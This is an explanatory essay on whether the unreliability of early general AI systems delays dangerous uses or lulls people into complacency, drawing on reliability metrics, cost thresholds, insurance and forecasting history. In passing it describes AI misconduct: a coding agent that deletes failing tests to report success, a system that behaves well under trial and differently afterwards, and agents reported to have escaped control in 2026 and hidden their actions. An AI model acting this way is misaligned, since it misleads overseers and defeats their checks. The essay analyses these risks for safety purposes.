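# Does the unreliability of early general AI systems buy time for safety work or waste it?

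## What is being asked, and what does “unreliable” mean?

General AI systems are computer programs that can attempt almost any task a person might do at a screen, such as answering questions, writing software, searching the web or handling email. Most are built on large language models. The best now produce results that had eluded leading specialists, but they also fail, often without warning, at chores most office workers would find easy. People who worry about severe harm from AI disagree about what this mix of ability and unreliability means for safety. Some think it gives researchers more time for safety work, because nobody hands an important job to a system that fails unpredictably. Others think it wastes time, because a technology that keeps failing looks harmless, so money and attention go elsewhere.

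GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good example of the mixture. For more than a decade, the best proven result on close pairs of prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the figure to 240. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, Astra helped lower it to 186 and improved a term in a bound on large prime gaps that had stood for more than 80 years. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on 100 everyday tasks in *ShellBench*, such as choosing a restaurant for a group from a folder of conflicting listings, bookings and vouchers. Astra succeeded in 62.5% of its attempts.

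The grading was harsh, since an attempt passed only if it met every requirement. On the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts across all the models picked the right venue, but only 220 passed, and 518 failed only because they did not name the files behind the choice. So 62.5% probably understates how often Astra's work would have been good enough for a forgiving user, though it is still a strange score for a system that can advance number theory.

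### The delay claim and the complacency claim

The delay claim has three parts, any of which could be false. Companies and governments must hold back from dangerous uses until systems become reliable. The wait must be long enough for safety research to produce something usable. And people must spend the wait on safety work, meaning research, engineering and policy that aim to prevent severe harm from AI, not improvements such as making an assistant better at booking restaurants.

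Some sources support the idea that unreliability holds deployment back. Much of this support concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes uncertainty about agents' reliability, security and trustworthiness as a barrier to their adoption. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a plain-language account of their research at Princeton, expect reliability to remain a barrier unless developers work on it separately from accuracy. The policy analyst Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, observes that language models are largely absent from safety-critical jobs, where a failure would injure people or damage the environment, but that companies rolled out the same models abruptly and widely everywhere else.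 The delay claim therefore depends a good deal on which uses are dangerous.

The complacency claim is that visible failures lower people's concern, effort then falls or goes to the wrong problems, and dependable systems arrive sooner than anyone had planned for. This claim is also testable, since it would look weak if spending on safety had climbed steadily through years of embarrassing AI mistakes, or if work on those mistakes had helped with later systems.

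The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" that bears on both claims. Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Waiting feels sensible while AI is clumsy and unreliable, but whether it is sensible depends on how long that period lasts and what people do during it.

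### Time, effort and relevance

The two claims do not contradict each other. The delay claim is mostly about how much time there is, and the complacency claim is mostly about how well people use it. A crude piece of accounting puts them on one scale:

W = T × E × R

W is the amount of useful safety work. T is the lead time between the first signs of a dangerous ability and its dependable use in the world. E is the effort people put into safety per unit of time. R is relevance, the degree to which that effort still helps with later, more capable systems. All four are measured relative to an imagined world in which the same abilities arrived already reliable, and each equals 1 in that world.

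Suppose unreliability lengthens T by 50% but complacency cuts E by 40%, with R unchanged. Then W = 1.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.9, so a tenth less useful work gets done despite the extra time. Effort could fall by a third before it cancelled out the extra time. If early failures also gave researchers realistic things to study and raised relevance (R) to 1.2, W would be 1.08, a small net gain.

These figures are invented, and the formula leaves things out. Some research takes years however much money it has, so doubling E does not always make up for halving T. Timing also matters because if planners expect six years and get four, the work they scheduled for years five and six never happens, and the average effort over the real lead time is lower than planned.

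T also depends on what counts as deployment, which here means any real use of a system, including use inside the company that built it. A bank's caution about buying an unreliable agent doesn't stop the developer from using a stronger, unreleased model for its own research. If the dangerous use is internal, customers' hesitation may not lengthen T at all.

### Three ways to fail

Capability is what a system can do at its best, or on average, in a test. Reliability is harder to define. In classical engineering, it is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this definition does not yet transfer to AI agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so "failure" is ambiguous. Nobody can list in advance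 all the web pages, tools and instructions it will encounter. Its environment also changes as other software and the users change. We therefore need a looser definition, in which reliability is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds across repeated runs and varied conditions, and how limited the harm is when it fails.

AI systems can fail in at least three ways. A system may lack the ability to do a task and fail on every try. It may have the ability but use it inconsistently, sometimes failing at a request it has handled before. Or it may competently pursue the wrong aim, as a coding agent would if it deleted the failing tests so it could report that no tests fail.

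Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to measure part of this. They run a fixed model on the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two terms:

Error = Bias² + Variance

If the answer to a multiple-choice question is B, the error of a model that always picks C is all bias, while the error of a model that scatters its answers over A, C and D is mostly variance. The share of error that comes from variance runs from 0, where every mistake repeats, to 1, where all of the error is inconsistency. This share doesn't distinguish a model that cannot find the answer from one that is pursuing a different goal, because both would show up as bias. Telling them apart takes other evidence, such as whether the model can do the task under a different prompt.

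Only inconsistency and lack of ability are unreliability in the ordinary sense, and lack of ability counts only when users can't predict where the gaps lie. A pocket calculator's inability to translate French doesn't make it unreliable, because users don't expect it to translate. With general AI, users often can't guess what the system will fail at. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of these systems "jagged": a system may answer expert-level science questions and then miscount the objects in a picture, so a task's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to whether the system can do it.

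A system that pursues the wrong aim may still be reliable, doing the same thing each time, working around obstacles and finishing the job. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated by their measures while its goals conflict with what the user intended. Such a system becomes more dangerous as its reliability improves, which is why anyone would welcome unreliability as a brake.

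Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat unreliability more broadly, counting unauthorised or dishonest conduct by an agent as a type of reliability failure. That makes sense for an engineer who has to approve a product, but it would confuse the question of whether unreliability delays danger, because it would count the danger as part of what delays it.

### Many steps and many tries

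Small error rates per step compound quickly over long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, all n steps are necessary, and the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. To succeed on 99% of such tasks, an agent needs about 99.99% per step, or one error in 10,000 steps. Rabanser and colleagues think that autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs 99.9% to 99.999% success before unreliability stops being an issue. Even 99.9% success on 100-step tasks allows only about one error in 100,000 steps.

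Real agents do not fit the assumptions very well. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its own slips has an effective error rate of 0.1% per step, and completes the 100-step task about 90% of the time. Correlated errors, however, can make agents less reliable than a calculation that assumes independence suggests. If an agent errs once in 100 decisions and an equally fallible agent checks its work, multiplying the two rates suggests one uncaught error in every 10,000 decisions. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and a checker that misses the same things as the agent it checks catches very few of its errors. The 37% figure gives a sense of scale but does not predict how any particular agent will perform. Researchers also measure the effect of task length directly, using time horizons. An agent's time horizon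 is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate.

Success over repeated tries is a separate issue, and two scores with similar names measure it. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. Pass^k, which *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced for simulated customer-service work, is the chance that all k tries succeed. For an agent that succeeds on 90% of independent tries, pass@8 is practically 100% and pass^8 is about 43%.

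Which score matters depends on the job. If a program such as a proof checker or a software test can check the answers, one success in eight attempts is enough, because the user can keep the good attempt and discard the rest. An airline agent that handles refunds gets only one attempt with each customer. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on success under repeated sampling and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance.

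To estimate either score, testers run each task more than k times and count the successes. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, there are 120 ways to choose three of the 10, and in 56 of them all three runs are successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or about 47%. Only two runs failed, so every choice of three contains at least one success, and the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. Testers then average the estimates over all tasks.

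Averaging can mislead, as ShellBench shows. If Astra had an independent 62.5% chance of passing each try at every task, it would have passed all three tries about 24% of the time and at least one about 95% of the time. Koc and colleagues report 48.8% and 75.1%, because Astra did well on some tasks and repeatedly failed others. In roughly a quarter of the groups of three tries, all three failed, and in about another quarter the result changed from one try to the next. The groups without a success look like lack of ability and the mixed groups like inconsistency, although three tries are too few to be sure about any single task.

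### Four dimensions of reliability

Consistency across tries is only part of what people want from a reliable colleague. In February 2026 Rabanser and colleagues proposed four dimensions, which they drew from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and broke down into twelve metrics for testing models:

- Consistency: does the agent behave the same way when it runs again under the same conditions? An airline agent that grants a refund on three of five identical requests and refuses it on the other two does not.
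- Robustness: does performance hold up when conditions shift a little? A tool may time out, a database may return its fields in a new order, or a customer may write "Friday AM" where another wrote "Friday morning".
- Predictability: does the agent's stated confidence tell the user when to trust it? A code reviewer whose 90%-confident warnings are right 55% of the time is worse than useless for deciding what to block.
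- Safety: how bad are the failures? Two file-management agents may each complete 80% of their tasks, but one misnames folders when it fails and the other permanently deletes shared documents.

The dimensions are designed to be independent of raw ability, as the formula for consistency of outcomes shows. For a task on which the agent succeeds with frequency p, the score is (2p − 1)². It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always completes nine tasks and never completes a tenth has 90% accuracy and a consistency of 1. An agent that completes each of the ten tasks 90% of the time has the same accuracy but a consistency of 0.64. An owner can avoid the first agent's failures by not giving it the tenth task, but the second agent may fail on any of the ten.

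Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is worth measuring separately from capability because current agents are still far from always right on realistic work, and new, harder tests keep appearing as agents master the old ones. They accept that a sufficiently capable system would be reliable anyway, but only at the limit, since a system that is always right is also always consistent.

In this list, "safety" means keeping harm limited during legitimate work. It excludes hostile attacks and the question of whether the system has the right aims. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look fine on average. Accuracy can also hide safety failures. Among the ShellBench attempts that met every correctness requirement, 11.2% still broke a safety requirement,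 though Koc and colleagues did not measure how much harm those breaches would have done.

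## How could unreliability delay dangerous uses of AI?

Unreliability could delay dangerous uses of AI in three ways. Buyers, insurers and regulators may refuse a system that fails unpredictably. A system that cannot finish long tasks may be unable to carry out a harmful plan with many steps. And people usually survive the failures of weak systems, so they can learn what to fix before stronger ones arrive. Each of these mechanisms works for only some uses of AI, and the exceptions include several of the most worrying uses.

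### When is an unreliable system worth using?

Suppose a company is deciding whether to give a task to a system that succeeds with probability p. A success is worth V to the company, a failure costs it L, and checking the result costs c either way. The average gain from each use is

pV − (1 − p)L − c

Use pays when this is zero or more. Gathering the terms in p gives p(V + L) ≥ L + c, so the threshold is

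p ≥ (L + c) / (V + L)

If a working feature is worth 100, a failed attempt wastes 20 and reviewing the code costs 10, the threshold is 30/120, or 25%. A coding assistant that fails three times out of four would still break even. A driverless taxi trip might be worth 10 to the operator, while a serious crash costs 1,000,000. Nobody can check a turn before the car makes it, so c is 0. The threshold is then 1,000,000/1,000,010, or about 99.999%, which allows about one crash in 100,000 trips.

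A system that succeeded 99% of the time at both coding and driving would be far more reliable than coding requires, but it would have to fail a thousand times less often before it was fit to drive. So unreliability delays the use of AI for years in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

Checking can greatly lower the reliability threshold. In the coding example, a failure costs only 20 because a programmer catches it. If faulty code went straight to customers and each failure cost 400, the threshold would be 400/500, or 80%. A review costing 10 lowers it to 25%. But if reviewers had to redo most of the work, at a cost of 80, the threshold would be 83%, slightly higher than without review.

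The formula compares using the system with leaving the task undone. Usually, though, a person would do the task if the system didn't, and people fail too. If a person succeeds with probability h and using the system saves an amount s, the system is the better choice when p ≥ h − s/(V + L). In the coding example, a saving of 60 makes up for a success rate 50 percentage points below the programmer's. In the driving example, a saving of 5 per trip makes up for a gap of about 0.0005 percentage points, so the car has to be practically as reliable as the human driver.

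Whether buyers use a system depends on how predictable its failures are, as well as how often it fails. Imagine tasks where success is worth 100, failure costs 900 and checking is impossible, so a system must succeed more than 90% of the time to be worth using. A system that fails on a fifth of these tasks without warning loses 100 per task on average, and a sensible buyer refuses it. If the buyer could tell in advance which tasks would fail, they would withhold those and gain an average of 80 per task across the whole set. The delay could therefore end without the system getting any better at the work, if it learned to flag the tasks it was about to get wrong.

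### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of Rabanser's co-authors on the reliability research, made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too.

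Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where errors do serious harm. Developers improve a product by putting it to use, collecting data on how it performs, and fixing what went wrong. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, went through this loop in hours because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of driving on real roads could be only a little bigger than the one before. Narayanan and Kapoor call this pattern a "capability-reliability gap" and think it has also held back AI agents for lower-risk tasks, such as booking travel.

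Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to AI with the wrong aims. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, people would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Organisations let a system make consequential decisions only after it has done well at less important ones, so Narayanan and Kapoor think a system that misreads commands this badly would never reach that stage.

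This argument is good for error-prone systems but much weaker for a system that behaves well during a trial period and differently afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem, partly because developers can examine a model's internals. They may be right, but in that case the protection comes from research on detecting deception, and unreliability helps only if the deceptive system slips up often enough for someone to notice.

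Critics have disputed the claim that slow adoption makes AI a normal technology. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI's abilities, now uneven, will expand to cover everything a person can do. theahura proposes achieving this by paying people to record themselves doing a task, then training the next model on the recordings.

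If that works, it removes the gaps in ability that keep AI out of many jobs. It would probably help less with driving, where the last failures to be fixed involve rare events that appear in few recordings. Neither reply really disputes that unreliable systems spread slowly through risky work. The critics argue that the slow period could end, and that we can infer little from it about what comes next.

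### Who pays for a failure?

In the threshold formula, L is the loss to whoever makes the decision, which may be much smaller than the total loss to everyone. If the taxi operator had to pay only a tenth of the cost of a crash, it would accept one crash in 10,000 trips instead of one in 100,000. The refusal mechanism therefore depends on courts, regulators or insurers making the company that uses the system pay for the harm.

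Unreliability may do little to delay the use of AI systems whose harm is diffuse or can't be traced. Narayanan and Kapoor list mining, meatpacking and steamboats among the industries that neglected safety while other people suffered the harm, until regulation changed the incentives. In aviation, regulators have held AI to the existing safety standards and can penalise companies that miss them. A plane crash also has an identifiable cause and immediately affects the airline's reputation. But researchers still dispute which social harms come from recommendation algorithms, and social media companies went on competing to make their feeds rely more on them.

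Some insurers have refused to cover AI risks because the technology is unpredictable. Mosaic Insurance sells specialist cover for AI-enhanced software, but it declined to cover the risks of language models such as ChatGPT and called their outputs "a black box", according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge*. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to US insurers, has written three general liability clauses that exclude various injuries and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover.

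Whether any of this stops companies from using AI is less clear. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the three clauses, said he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers would cover the risk for an extra premium. Lam argued that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure a customer at all. If so, an exclusion could help a business continue using AI by letting it keep its other coverage.

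An exclusion also can't deter a company that doesn't know about it. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports Erin Kenneally's view that most companies that have lost cover for AI don't know it. Kenneally's company aims to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has an interest in the problem looking large. But if she is even roughly right, many firms are greatly underestimating what a failure would cost them when they decide how to use AI.

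### Plans with many steps

The difficulty of long tasks could hold back attackers, or an AI system that pursued the wrong aim, even though the need for liability insurance wouldn't. A plan of 20 steps, each with a 90% chance of success, works about 12% of the time if one failed step ruins it. An AI agent attempting a fraud from beginning to end would usually make a mistake somewhere, and the mistake might alert the victim.

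However, this assumes that the AI has to do everything alone and gets one chance at each step. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a targeted phishing attack, in which someone gathers personal details from social media, picks victims, writes convincing messages and uses the stolen passwords. They use it to show that a model asked for one persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from crime. The example also shows how easily a person can divide up the work. If the person notices each failed step and can try it up to three times, the success rate per step rises from 90% to 99.9%, and the 20-step plan works 98% of the time. A criminal with an unreliable assistant may therefore be able to do some things years before the assistant could do them alone.

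Some steps are hard to repeat. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, another essay for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that people don't get from reading. Companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments can track dangerous materials. Most of the delay these obstacles cause would remain even if AI systems never made a mistake, so it would be wrong to credit that part to unreliability or count it as a gain in lead time (T).

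### One success in fifty tries

Unreliability is least likely to delay dangerous uses when someone can try again and recognise success. The relevant measure is then pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 5% per attempt, 50 attempts give about a 92% chance, which would be adequate for someone who needs only one way into a network.

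The threshold formula gives the same answer. Suppose a working break-in is worth 100,000 to an attacker, while the computing wasted on a failure and the check on whether an attempt worked cost 1 each. Using the AI then breaks even at a success rate of 0.002%, or one in 50,000. Security researchers have long worked this way with fuzzers, which are programs that feed another program huge numbers of odd inputs to find the very few that crash it.

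Real attempts aren't independent, and a model that lacks the ability for a task may fail at it every time. This matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which company to rob. Suppose the 5% is an average over 100 targets, of which the model can always break five and never break the other 95. Fifty attempts on one randomly chosen target still give only a 5% chance of success, but one attempt on each of 50 different targets gives a 97% chance of breaking at least one. Such an attacker can therefore take advantage of a model whose uneven performance puts off ordinary buyers.

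Detection matters much more. If every failed attempt carries a 10% chance that defenders notice and shut the attacker out, the chance of success within 50 attempts falls from 92% to about 34%. With a 50% chance of detection per failure, it falls below 10%. So unreliability remains a serious handicap for attacks on a closely watched system, but it gives little protection when the attacker can practise in private, for instance by searching a downloaded copy of widely used software for flaws.

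The other requirement is recognising success, which is much harder in some fields than in others. A person testing a break-in usually knows at once whether it worked. Someone with 50 different AI-written recipes for a dangerous substance would have to make and test each one, which is slow and could well kill them. The checking cost c is then so high that a 5% success rate is nearly worthless.

### Use inside the developer

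The company that builds a model can use it even when customers are too cautious to, and its own threshold can be very low. A developer might ask a model for ways to improve its training methods and test each suggestion in a small experiment. If a good idea is worth 1,000, a bad one wastes 5 and the experiment costs 20, the threshold is 25/1,005, or about 2.5%, so one good idea in 40 is enough. Both L and c are low because the developer has expert staff, automatic tests and no customers to offend.

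In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that the risks of AI came mainly from deployment rather than development, so the speed of progress inside laboratories was secondary. They partly changed their minds after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of control during 2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also wrote that they had underrated how uneven AI's abilities could be, so progress in areas such as cybersecurity came faster than they expected. This is a considerable concession, because their argument relies on products spreading slowly.

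A model can also be a problem when it isn't in use. The Centre for Future Generations article *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that a dangerous model still exists inside the company even if the company decides not to release it. Thieves could copy it, or the company could leak it by accident, as happened with Meta's LLaMA model.

Internal use could shorten the delay if models that are right one time in 40 help build models that are right far more often. The journalist Derek Thompson, considering what would follow if AI could improve itself in this way, observes that cars never turned themselves into fighter jets. In the keynote talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. He takes the possibility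 seriously but isn't very worried about it. This exception is a problem for the delay argument, because a 2.5% success rate can be good enough for the research that might cause the discontinuity.

### Failures that people survive

An early failure can be useful if it does little damage and shows what would have gone wrong later on a larger scale. Kapoor and Narayanan see the incidents of 2026 this way. The agents' misconduct became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that by November one incident at OpenAI had led to inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. A theoretical paper would be unlikely to prompt such a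 response.

People still have to draw the right lesson, and in this case they disagreed about what it was. Many AI safety researchers blamed a failure to give the models the right aims. Security specialists mostly blamed companies for skipping basic precautions, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that existing methods would have prevented the best-known incident. Nguyen and colleagues worry that calling a model "rogue" leads investigators to focus on its behaviour rather than on the managers who set up the conditions for it. Each diagnosis leads to a different repair, and at least some of the effort will go into repairs that don't matter much.

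Investigators learn most from the agents they catch, which tend to be the clumsy ones. Training staff to look for obvious traces may help a company detect earlier kinds of agent but leave it badly prepared for one that hides them.

In the formula W = T × E × R, survivable failures mainly raise effort (E) and relevance (R). They may well reduce time (T), because a developer that fixes the failures has a more dependable product and can sell it sooner. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch has raised this concern about work on reliability.

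### Does slow adoption cover the worst uses?

One objection is that the economy's slow uptake of AI is weak evidence of how terrorists, hostile governments or a handful of researchers with an unreleased model would behave. Kapoor and Narayanan largely accept this. In their essay on government intervention, they explain that slow adoption was their argument about jobs. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and they say that an attacker can skip slow organisational change. They had also excluded military AI from the original essay, saying that it involves classified abilities and needs a separate analysis.

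The delay argument therefore applies to a smaller but important set of dangers, those that arise only after someone has given an AI system lasting authority over something valuable, such as a power grid, a hospital's drug orders or a large fund. The people in charge could lose a great deal from a single failure, so they have reason to wait until the system is very reliable. The argument doesn't cover dangers that a single success is enough to cause.

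In cybersecurity, unreliability might even make matters worse. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies most need AI's help finding their own weaknesses. Institutions like these are also slow to adopt new technology. If criminals start using a tool when it works 5% of the time and hospitals wait until it works 99% of the time, hospitals are more exposed to attack in the meantime.

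Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful, because defenders have adapted to a similar threat before. When the internet was new, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders then adopted automated testing, rewards for people who reported flaws, and better patching, and they had full access to their own systems. They can also retry as easily as any attacker when looking for flaws. Repairing flaws is harder. A bad patch can take a hospital's records offline, so L is high and someone has to test each fix before installing it. Unless that testing becomes much easier, unreliable AI will probably speed up the discovery of weaknesses more than their repair.

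## How could unreliability make people less careful?

Unreliable AI can make people careless in several ways. A funder may conclude from a system's blunders that danger is decades away, or may ignore new predictions because earlier ones failed. A programmer who supervises an AI agent may stop checking its work once it is usually right. A developer may fix the visible faults and, when no more appear, take that as proof that the system is safe. The evidence for these effects ranges from controlled experiments to a story about the future.

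### Brooks's inference from driverless cars

The roboticist Rodney Brooks reasons from present failure in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a 2019 blog post. He takes AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system with human-level abilities. Such a system could drive a car, he argues, so AGI can't arrive before self-driving cars. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, had said that driverless cars would join the traffic slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks infers that AGI must be at least that far off, and his own guess is the year 2300. He concludes that "we can not say anything sensible today" about the promises or threats of something so distant, because people will have remade the world before it comes.

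The first step is sound if AGI means a system that can do whatever a person can, but the date is less well supported. A reader of the post collected interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within about five years, followed by the long phase-in. Brooks replied that the early services would cover only limited areas and that Urmson still put full autonomy decades away. But a phase-in includes the years needed to build and finance the cars. An AGI could exist in a laboratory long before driverless cars replaced most other cars, so the length of the phase-in doesn't set a minimum time until AGI.

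Brooks told another reader that rare, difficult situations were delaying the cars, rather than average performance. The delay is therefore due to reliability, and a driverless taxi needs far more of that than most office work does. This makes progress in driving a poor measure of how fast AI as a whole is progressing.

A system can also be dangerous without being AGI. Brooks's limit applies only to systems that can do everything a person can, but a system that can't turn a car across traffic may still be able to find flaws in software. The agents that got out of control at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 could not do everything a person can.

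Even a correct forecast of 50 years wouldn't support the last step. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that if telescopes showed an alien ship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Brooks could answer that nobody has seen the ship or knows what kind of world it will land in. This is a serious point, but it concerns relevance (R) more than time (T). If today's safety work will be useless for later systems, doing more of it is a waste whenever they arrive. To show that the work will be useless, Brooks would have to examine the work itself, and slow progress in self-driving cars is very little evidence about that.

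### How much should old hype count?

A broader version of the argument is that AI experts have promised human-level machines before, so perhaps we should discount anyone who says such machines are close now. Muehlhauser (2016) investigated the field's record for the funder Open Philanthropy by reading histories of AI and tracking down the original predictions.

Some early AI forecasts deserve their bad reputation. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of progress in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994. The evidence for other famous examples is weaker. *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied having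 said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% thought human-level AI was more than 50 years away and only 27% expected it within 20.

Muehlhauser dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and a collection of published forecasts contained only three individual predictions of it between 1971 and 1992. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. So there was one big wave of failed optimism about human-level AI, followed by a different kind of hype. That is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but weak support for discounting every forecast heavily. The collection was also narrow, since about 70% of its forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, or people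 one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

Muehlhauser also asked whether the early optimists would have fooled him. He thinks they might have if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and mostly talked to them. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with sceptics such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, especially if he had read the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique. He admits this is a guess made with hindsight. If he's right, people can guard against hype by studying the technical arguments, and someone who dismisses a new warning because old forecasts failed hasn't done that.

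### Lost credibility and the missing alarm

A field can also lose supporters when its predictions fail. In 1966 a US advisory committee found that machines had not translated any general scientific text and had no immediate prospect of doing so, and the government cancelled all its funding for machine translation. In 1973 a critical report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. The damage may have been less widespread than these examples suggest. Muehlhauser cites the historian and AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who thought that hopes for useful applications kept overall funding up and that a boom began around 1975.

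These governments cut research on AI, which is different from research on its dangers. The cuts show that disappointed funders can react strongly. The idea that failed forecasts make people ignore safety warnings rests on an analogy with these cuts, and I would not give it much weight without direct evidence.

Failed forecasts may also make experts reluctant to predict rapid progress. By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had learned to avoid optimistic predictions. Opening a panel discussion in 1984, near the height of the expert-system boom, Drew McDermott urged the field to prevent an "AI Winter" by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". This was sensible advice for a field that had oversold itself, but an expert who fears sounding like Simon may also hesitate to say that something powerful is close.

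Yudkowsky expects that hesitation to last almost until AGI arrives. He starts from an experiment Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. People look to one another to see whether there is an emergency, while everyone tries to look calm. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

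Yudkowsky argues that no AI milestone will work like that, because people will always be able to dispute what it means. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, for example, the result partly showed that chess was easier to automate than people had thought. Unreliability makes the problem worse. Yudkowsky says leading researchers judge AGI to be distant because their own work is hard and they see how stupid their systems still are. But frontier researchers always work on things that barely function, so their work may feel hard until AGI arrives. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

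Later events partly support his view. According to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, people had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was imminent, and machines reached all of them, but most people still did not conclude that it was. We would also expect this if the tests were bad signs of imminent AGI.

Readers raised several objections under the essay. One suggested that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, and could perhaps train themselves to respond to a chosen AI milestone too. Another challenged Yudkowsky's use of a survey of 352 researchers. Respondents asked about automating every occupation gave a 50% chance of it happening within 121 years, while those asked about automating every task gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that people were giving socially acceptable answers. But the first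 group had already estimated when a series of increasingly difficult occupations would be automated, and may have chosen a late final date to be consistent.

A third reader compared the wait for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, so a forecaster who says "20 more" just before the 1 comes up has made no mistake. But if each roll stands for a year, someone who hears "about 20 years" and does nothing for five is taking a risk of about 23% (1 − 0.95^5) that AGI will arrive in that time.

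### When people stop checking

There is much better evidence for automation complacency, the decline in human monitoring when an automated system usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

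In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do two flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers also had to catch any faults the system missed. For some volunteers the system's success rate stayed constant, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and for others it switched between the two. Volunteers with the constant system caught about 33% of its failures, compared with about 82% for those with the changing one. When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the failures. This is somewhat reassuring about general AI, because a system whose performance varies a lot may keep its supervisors alert.

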